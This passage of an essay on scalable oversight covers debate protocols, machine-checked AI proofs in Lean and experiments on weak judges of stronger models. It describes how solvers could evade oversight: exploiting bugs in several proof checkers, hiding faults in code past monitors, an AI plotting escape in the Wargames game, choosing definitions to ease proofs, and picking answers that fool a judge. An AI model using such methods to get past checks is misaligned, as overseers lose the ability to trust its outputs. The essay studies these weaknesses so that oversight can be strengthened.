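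Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides an error in the same way at the next level, his estimate there will be off by about 0.01. She therefore gains little from an error she can't locate herself.

This also makes it easy for Bob to attack honest arguments, because he can express a little doubt about everything. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose that a drug counts as effective if most studies find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the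 majority, a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs every one of 1,000 subclaims to be true, ρ is 1,000.

Their main theorem has two parts. In the first, if Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim and has a stable way of dividing up the question, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average in a debate with d levels, whatever Bob does. The second part does not assume stability. For every strategy Alice might use, some Bob with comparable computing power can limit her average earnings to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small amount η. If Alice's arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects true claims along with false ones, so an overseer loses useful answers but does not accept wrong ones more often.

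"Comparable" effort still includes a good deal of extra work for Bob. His effort grows in proportion to 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is a factor of 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. It also grows as 1/η², and η has to be well below 1/ρ^(d+1) for the limit to be informative. With ρ = 4 and five levels, 1/η² is therefore more than 16 million.

The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who have since become co-authors found the error and repaired the proof. The 2023 paper's main theorem about random human answers was better protected against such errors, because its authors had checked a version of it in Lean.

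The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in October, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice says which of her subclaims are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to dispute. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim and that a majority is enough. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers do not support it, so Bob can pick one at random and catch a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single false subclaim could reverse the conclusion, so Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive.

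If the disputed subclaim divides into further subclaims, Bob picks again. Over d levels, he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this minimum is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repetitions are enough to catch a false claim 99% of the time. With 99 subclaims at every level, the full argument would have about 9.5 billion parts. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate's guarantee holds only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

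Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. This limit applies to the halving debate, where each claim depends on two halves that must both be right, so ρ is 2, and a calculation of about a million steps has 20 levels. The debaters' work is then at least proportional to 2^20, about a million, so they save no work compared with checking every step.

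Many safety claims are like this if the argument goes through a program's inputs one at a time, since a single dangerous input makes them false. Debate can still help if the solver finds a short argument, such as one that points to the line of code that caps a drug pump's dose, or if Bob knows where the error is. The new protocols add a defence against hidden errors in arguments that fail only if they contain many errors, one of the two kinds of argument that Barnes and Christiano already considered trustworthy.

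This restriction still applies when there is only one solver. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, both with good reason to argue and at least one of them truthful. They construct interactive proofs with a single solver for calculations whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human answers changes. In one version, the judge needs a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε, so on the order of 100 when ε is 1%. That version is secure only against solvers with limited computing power. They also cite a proof by other researchers that no such method works for every calculation that consults a black box, because if the result depends on every answer, the judge must check them all.

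### When the judge is a person

These theorems about debate define the right answer as the one people would reach if they judged every step of the argument. A short debate can replace a very long deliberation, but it can't correct a mistake that people would also make in that deliberation. The judge can reduce the effect of random mistakes, but not systematic ones, by asking several people. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic mistakes.

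*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI's alignment team, suggests a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. Bob may then replace whichever human answers he likes with his own, up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of human errors of that size.

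It is hard to decide which questions to use when measuring how often people are wrong. They might be wrong about one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, but debaters choose what to ask, and training rewards them for whatever wins, so every question that reaches the judge could be one that people get wrong. Measuring errors on the questions that trained debaters ask would avoid this, but there may be no reliable answers to compare the human answers with.

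A commenter raised this problem and asked which arguments could still work under such a rule. If the question is whether one particular program halts, Bob could overrule every answer about that program, since questions about it are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. One reply was that larger teams with more time could provide better answers to compare with. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. That would show how much protection is possible without stopping useful progress, but not whether that much is enough.

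The rule for combining the subclaims also has to be right. Li and colleagues assume that everyone accepts this rule before the debate starts and that people can easily tell whether it fits the question. A rule such as "accept the claim if most sound papers support it" might work in social science, but not if the papers all rely on the same faulty data. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a post about using AI for alignment research, expresses doubt that debate will work for such research, because debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. The accompanying 2026 paper, which has the same title, adds that training against human reviewers leaves mainly the mistakes those reviewers are least likely to catch.

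Debate still has some advantage over Shamir's method on questions with no formal definition, such as which refrigerator best suits a buyer's long-term values, because the judge only needs opinions about small points. A debater can point out a noisy compressor that the buyer would have overlooked. But the theorems give a guarantee only if careful judgements about such points add up to the right choice, and nobody has proved that they do for refrigerators or for alignment research.

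Debate can also cover actions if the debaters argue about each one before the system takes it. Irving and colleagues suggest a separate debate for every action during training, but none once the system is in use. People would then rely on what the system had learned, without checking each action beforehand. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* says this would also require good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and assurance that training has explored enough of the possible strategies. Even with all of these and continued training during use, the sketch claims sufficient safety only where the stakes are low, meaning that no single mistake is a disaster.

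## What machine-checked mathematics shows

Mathematics offers the closest real test so far of the claim that a weaker overseer can check a stronger solver. In autumn 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Some of the proofs were far too long for anyone to read, so mathematicians relied on a small program to check them.

### How Lean checks a proof

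That program is part of Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before the symbol `:=` is the statement, which means that for any two propositions p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" is true.

The proof term comes after the symbol. Lean treats a proof of "p and q" as a pair, with the proof of p first and the proof of q second. The term makes a new pair from the two items of h in reverse order.

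The kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, works out what each item proves. Since h.2 proves q and h.1 proves p, the new pair proves "q and p", which matches the statement. If the items were swapped, the first would prove p where the statement needs a proof of q, and the check would fail. The theorem covers infinitely many propositions, but the kernel can check it without trying any of them.

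The proof terms of serious theorems are enormous, so nobody writes them by hand. People give short instructions, such as "simplify both sides", and a program called the elaborator, which is much larger than the kernel, turns these into terms. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the elaborator as "untrusted by design". Even if the elaborator contains mistakes or the proof's author is dishonest, the kernel should still reject a bad term. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without knowing anything about its business.

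An overseer therefore has to trust the kernel and the statement, including any definitions the statement uses. The overseer must also look at the axioms, which are assumptions a proof may use without proving them. Lean lists these for any theorem. The theorem above needs none, and most of mathematics needs only three standard ones. A cheat could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, but the axiom would appear in the list.

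The list of axioms a theorem depends on can change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem about even numbers that used two of the standard axioms in one release of Lean and all three in the next. The theorem's meaning was the same, but Lean had found a different proof for a fact the theorem relied on.

Authors can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors.

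### Proofs too long for referees

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Xataka reports that after four years, a panel of twelve referees was only 99% sure that the proof was correct. Hales then led a project to write it out in a form a computer could check, which finished in 2014 after about 20 person-years of work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had done the same for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean.

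The same month, OpenAI's models found a new proof rather than translating a known one. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that some 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to translate the result into Lean.

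The manuscript is 166 pages long. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the Lean code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. De Moura said in an interview in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the code has hundreds of thousands of lines and that members of the Lean community ran it through checkers they had built.

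The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far longer. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude after about six weeks' work. He wrote in a four-page note that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

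Alpöge published Lean code with the note, but no ordinary paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the code's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read it all.

A day after the release, the people who develop Lean and Mathlib announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on his blog in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

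| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement exactly |
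| Is the proof valid? | Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file himself and found that the five main theorems use only the three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Two independent checkers accepted the proof, nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

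This is strong evidence for the claim about oversight, in the kind of case that suits it best. Within two days, several people had independently established that the proof was valid, even though nobody could read it and nobody had found one in the previous 167 years.

They did need powerful computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat code, his machine quickly ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores. That was reasonable between people who trusted each other, but an overseer who suspected the developer would want a computer the developer didn't control.

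### When the checker is wrong

A bug in the kernel can still let a false proof through, as happened in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof only because its kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. Three days later another researcher reduced the faulty argument to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The developers had a fix an hour after he reported it.

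The false proof also passed a slightly out-of-date version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in a different programming language. That version had a bug unrelated to the kernel's, and the proof exploited both. Kumar believes this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen a report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

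Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people use several checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This protects well against accidents, but less well against a solver that looks for a proof exploiting a different bug in each checker. Each additional checker still makes such a proof harder to find.

AI has since helped find more of these bugs. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used a cybersecurity model to search the kernel and found several other mistakes, all of which nanoda would have caught. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) described a flaw outside the kernel that made Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem as checked. The developers have fixed all these bugs.

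Researchers have also begun to prove that the checkers themselves are correct. Con-leche comes with a proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. As a precaution, the developers wrote a second version, con-ron, in another language with a different compiler. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

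Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under close human supervision, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The official kernel checked that correctness proof, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the Riemann proof, so the result doesn't depend only on one piece of Claude's work checking another. An error would have had to get past programs that different people wrote in different languages. Sutherland puts the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero", and there is no obvious reason to put it much higher.

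Checking a proof can also be dangerous, because compiling Lean files can run any code the author put in them. Buzzard opened the Fermat files in a sandbox, a restricted environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete everything on his computer. For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities ran the final checks on an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code. If an overseer skipped such precautions, a hostile solver could act before the kernel had checked anything.

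### Whether it is the right theorem

Even a perfect kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Fermat's theorem is about positive integers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the formal statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

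That mistake would do little damage, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would be worse. If the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, the theorem would cover no values of n, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually safe from this problem. Mathlib's formal statement predates the proof, so the solver had no influence over what it had to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the statement.

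Superinteressante describes a debate among mathematicians about whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof answers the original question. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, lists four statements, any one of which would settle its version of the problem. Statements A and B assert that the flow always stays smooth when no external force acts on the fluid. C and D assert that it can break down when there is a smooth external force. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI proved C and D, which leaves open whether a fluid can develop a singularity without an external force. Lean can confirm which statement OpenAI proved, but people have to decide whether it is the one they cared about.

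Sometimes the formal theorem is weaker than the one in the accompanying paper, as with the time bound in OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems in them that come with Lean code. In about 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed the code proved its main result.

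Small projects have the same problem. After reading Buzzard's questions, the owners of the website Artificial Wasteland tested 26 Lean files behind claims on their pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

Buzzard says a Lean expert can usually judge a formal statement without much difficulty, but some are very long. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

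He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that its system proved it. This makes sense if any mistakes are accidental, because a random error in a long list of groups would probably make the theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence if the same solver also writes the definitions, since it could choose ones that make the theorem easier to prove.

Partly for such reasons, some leading Lean experts do not want to hurry. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage, because later theorems will depend on the definitions that people, or AI systems, write now.

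### What a valid proof leaves out

Mathematicians complained in September that they had learned very little from the Navier–Stokes proof, although few doubted it. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract "any human understanding" from it. Gómez-Serrano said the paper was "not written for humans" and didn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. He expects it to be useful after serious rewriting.

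Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint statement on 11 September. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them matters mainly as a sign of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has also responded to AI by requiring each paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to come with a video in which an author explains the work. Its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

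The Riemann proof raises the same problem on a larger scale. Alpöge says he has presented a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, and Techno-Science reports that he doesn't yet understand all of it. Rubinstein has published a draft explanation for other mathematicians. Sutherland, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), says much work remains to understand the details.

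An overseer who only wants to know whether a theorem is true doesn't need to understand its machine-checked proof. If the Riemann hypothesis were proved this way, mathematicians could use every result that depends on it without reading a line of the proof. But an overseer who can't follow a proof may be unable to tell whether its methods have other uses, such as breaking a cipher, or what the solver is likely to be able to do next. People also need that understanding to choose the next question themselves.

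A valid proof also doesn't show how the solver obtained it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent months on related problems with Alpöge, using OpenAI's tools among others. He told NPR he believes OpenAI, or possibly its agents, knew more about their work than the company has admitted. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the company says it did not access specific user data to solve the problem, but can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle this dispute, because the proof is valid whoever is right.

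Mathematicians are still better off with a formally checked proof they don't understand than with a fluent paper that may be wrong. Three papers in OpenAI's October release, none of which came with Lean code, have already been retracted because of a sign error.

### Software with a written specification

Outside mathematics, computer programs are the closest thing to theorems. An AI can supply a program with a proof that the program meets a written specification, as in proof-carrying code.

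Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. So the customer adds that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Now the program has to sort, but it could do so by trying every possible order, which for 20 different numbers means up to 2.4 × 10^18 attempts. To rule that out, the customer would also have to limit the running time.

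De Moura recalls that at Microsoft, proving a program correct cost ten times as much as writing it, so proofs were worth doing only in critical areas such as cryptography. AI has begun to change this. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues reported a test in which language models had to write programs for thousands of formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but only 27% of those in Lean.

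Con-leche, a year later, is a much more demanding piece of verified software. It is also fast enough to check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, and it needs about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. But Claude started with a better account of what the program should do than most programs have, because a proof checker has an unusually clear purpose and Mario Carneiro had already worked out a mathematical model of Lean's logic that Claude could build on.

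AI can also look for faults in code that has no proof. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks* reports that a free model trained to work in Lean found five previously unknown bugs in 57 collections of open-source code. As with Leike's critics, people can confirm each bug the model finds but can't conclude that no others remain.

Verified programs can still fail in ways their proofs don't cover. According to a Hacker News commenter, an examination of one verified program found two bugs. One let an attacker disable the program, which the specification hadn't ruled out. The other was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof had assumed was correct. The proven code itself contained no errors. That distinction may not matter to a user whose program crashes, but it helps engineers find the fault.

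Some government work comes close to having a specification. Mehta mentions in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that French researchers have used formal verification to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. The law sets out who should receive how much, so people can translate it into formal rules and check a program against them. Formal verification can't show whether the benefits are generous enough, or whether a different system would do more for poor children.

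Research strategy is even harder to specify. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but it can't show that the theorem was worth proving or that the proof's methods will be useful in later work. Mathematicians disagree about these questions even when they agree that every proof is correct. Someone who delegates alignment research to an AI needs this kind of judgement to decide which problems matter and whether an experiment's result is important.

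A language model's parameters are a precise list of numbers, so in principle a theorem could be about them. But nobody knows how to write a condition on those numbers that holds if and only if the model isn't trying to deceive people. Checking the model's proofs doesn't reveal its motives either. A solver that wanted to help mathematicians and one that wanted to win their trust for some other purpose could submit the same proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the kernel would accept it in both cases.

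## What experiments show about weak judges of strong models

Most work can't be checked by a program the way Lean's kernel checks a proof. A summary, an essay or a research plan needs a judge, either a person or another AI model, to read it and decide whether it is right. Researchers test such judges on questions with known answers, which they hide from the judge and then use to count its mistakes.

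### When a model judges better than it writes

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the verification-generation gap inside single models. A model wrote 128 answers to each question and then rated them all. The researchers kept the answers it rated highly and compared their accuracy with that of the whole set. If 40% of all the answers are right and 50% of the highly rated ones are, the gap is 10 percentage points. A gap of zero means that the highly rated answers were no more accurate than the whole set.

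On school mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap or a negative one with nearly every way of asking for a rating, while larger models usually had a positive gap. On trivia questions, even the large models had almost no gap. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering its answers raised that score by less than one percentage point. Apparently, a model that can't answer a trivia question can't check its own guess either.

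The sudoku results are more surprising. Sudoku is NP-hard when boards can be any size, but a finished board is quick to check. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 puzzles with 4 × 4 boards, where the checker only has to confirm that each row, column and block contains every number once. The Qwen-2 model with 7 billion parameters solved 2% of the puzzles and gained nothing by checking its answers. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9%, and 26% of the answers it kept after checking were right. The argument for oversight assumes that the overseer can carry out the check, but most of these models couldn't do so reliably, even though it took only a dozen easy steps.

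When one model judged another, the gap grew with the judge's ability and shrank with the solver's, because a stronger solver's mistakes are harder to notice. Using a smaller model to filter a larger model's answers did not always improve on the unfiltered answers. The gap also almost disappeared after models had trained for two or three rounds on answers they had approved.

Later work complicates the result about trivia. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with more training. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern with real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could recognise some thinly covered facts that they couldn't recall, but could do both for well-covered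 facts. One possible reason for the difference from the earlier study is that Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own guesses, which it may find harder to reject.

Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but often still confirmed the old one. A judge that did this would approve two contradictory answers.

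### Adding up unreliable judges

Several unreliable judges may do better together than one alone. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues had the model Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems. Their system, Weaver, then combined the ratings of 33 other models to choose one answer to each question.

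| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The first answer | 68.4% |
| The solver's repeated checks of its own answers | 66.9% |
| The most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect judge | 91.9% |

Weaver closes most of the gap to a perfect judge, and it needs the right answers to only about 1% of the questions. It estimates how much to trust each judge largely from how often the judges agree. In a simplified case, half of the answers are right and three judges make independent mistakes, equally often on right and wrong answers. If their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, the first two agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the last two on 62%. If every judge does better than a coin toss, no other accuracies produce those three rates, so the rates alone are enough to calculate how accurate each judge is.

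"Weak" in the title means unreliable. The judges had up to 72 billion parameters, so the largest were about the same size as the solver. The calculation also depends on the judges making different mistakes, which is more plausible when the solver hasn't been looking for answers that all of them will accept.

### Rating the overseer and the solver

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied overseers that are weaker than the solver. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get something past the other:

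- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer among the players.
- In Debate, the overseer is the judge, and both debaters play the solver's part.
- In Backdoor Code, an overseer looks for a fault that the solver has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company plots to escape while another AI monitors it, and a third narrates the story and decides who won.

Each model got two Elo ratings, the kind chess players have, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the solver. The overseer's chance of winning is

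1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400)),

where S is the solver's rating and O the overseer's. Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, about 9%. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ability. Their measure of general ability came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

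The lines differ a good deal between games. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the solver more than the overseer. Stronger solvers were more likely to write faults that worked, but they didn't hide them better.

From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues predicted how often oversight would succeed if the solver led by 400 points in general ability:

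| Game | Predicted success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is misleading, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. The 10% figure for Backdoor Code may be too low. In the games the models played, even the strongest solvers got past the weakest overseers hardly more than half the time, so that figure seems to come from extrapolating well beyond the models tested.

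These predictions already allow for repeated oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Leike's plan to have a trusted model align its successors is one such chain. Suppose the final solver is 1,200 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings. Suppose also that the game favours oversight, with an overseer rated 800 points above an equally capable solver. If the first overseer oversees the final solver directly, it is rated 400 points below the solver and succeeds 9% of the time. In a chain of three 400-point steps, each overseer is rated 400 points above its solver and succeeds 91% of the time, so all three succeed 75% of the time. Seven steps give the highest chance that every step succeeds, 83%.

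Without that initial advantage, splitting the gap into smaller steps lowers the chance of success. If equally capable players have equal chances, one 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time, but two 200-point steps both succeed only 6% of the time. So a chain needs a form of oversight in which the overseer has an advantage over an equally capable opponent. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that a model that has passed one step can be trusted to oversee the next. A flaw shared by every overseer in the chain would break both assumptions.

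### Debate and critics

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) traces how earlier experiments on debate reached conflicting results. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges did better with a debate than with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer and nobody replies. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges who could see all the material, and found small gains or none. Part of debate's early success therefore came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

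Studies of critics had more consistent results. William Saunders and colleagues (2022) and Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that critiques written by models helped people notice flaws in summaries and programs, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

Elasky and colleagues combined the two approaches. A solver wrote an answer, and the same model, acting as a critic, marked the answer right or wrong and gave reasons. A weaker judge with access to the whole problem then decided whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. The last column of the table compares debate with consultancy, using a score out of 100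 that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Solver's own solve rate | Judge's own solve rate | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
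| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes in the middle could easily be due to chance. Where debate helped, the judges approved fewer wrong answers. This matters in training because approving a wrong answer teaches the solver to repeat it.

The successful pairs differed from the rest in that the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections for itself. By contrast, among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the judge gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Instead, it mostly summarised what the critic had said.

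Every solver in the study was better at judging answers than at producing them, yet in two of the five solver-judge pairs the judge gained nothing from debate. This is a problem for the argument that oversight will work because checking is easier than doing. A strong model's ability to check is useful to a weaker overseer only if it helps the overseer judge better. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

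The critic's first message produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added almost nothing. One objection was enough to settle these short problems, so the experiment doesn't test the theory that debate gets its power from many turns. It also let every model argue for its own conclusion, so the judges mainly faced honest mistakes.

### A judge who is wrong 1% of the time

A solver that chooses its answers to please the judge is much harder to oversee. Suppose that 1% of wrong answers fool a judge, who rates them as highly as right ones. A single wrong answer then has a 1% chance of success. If the solver writes k wrong answers independently and submits the one with the highest rating, the chance that it fools the judge is

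1 − 0.99^k.

If a judge has an independent 99% chance of catching each wrong answer, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 10% for ten wrong answers, 63% for 100 and 99.996% for 1,000. The judge still catches 99% of mistakes, but the selected answer is one of those it missed.

A sound check can withstand this kind of search. In the test for telling two graphs apart, a false claim passes 20 rounds with a probability below one in a million, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is below 0.1%. Ten more rounds would bring that chance back below one in a million. A reviewer can't improve in the same way by rereading a report, because someone who misses a flaw the first time will often miss it again.

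Mixing in some right answers helps only if they are fairly common. Suppose the judge also approves 90% of right answers. If half of the solver's answers are right, about 1% of the approved answers are wrong. If one in 1,000 is right, about 92% of the approved answers are wrong. Weaver had a similar difficulty on AIMO 2024, a set of competition problems for which few of the 100 answers were right.

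In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and also judged them. For programs picked at random, the judge's approval rate was 20 points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When the judge picked its favourite of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, because approval rose to almost 90% while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

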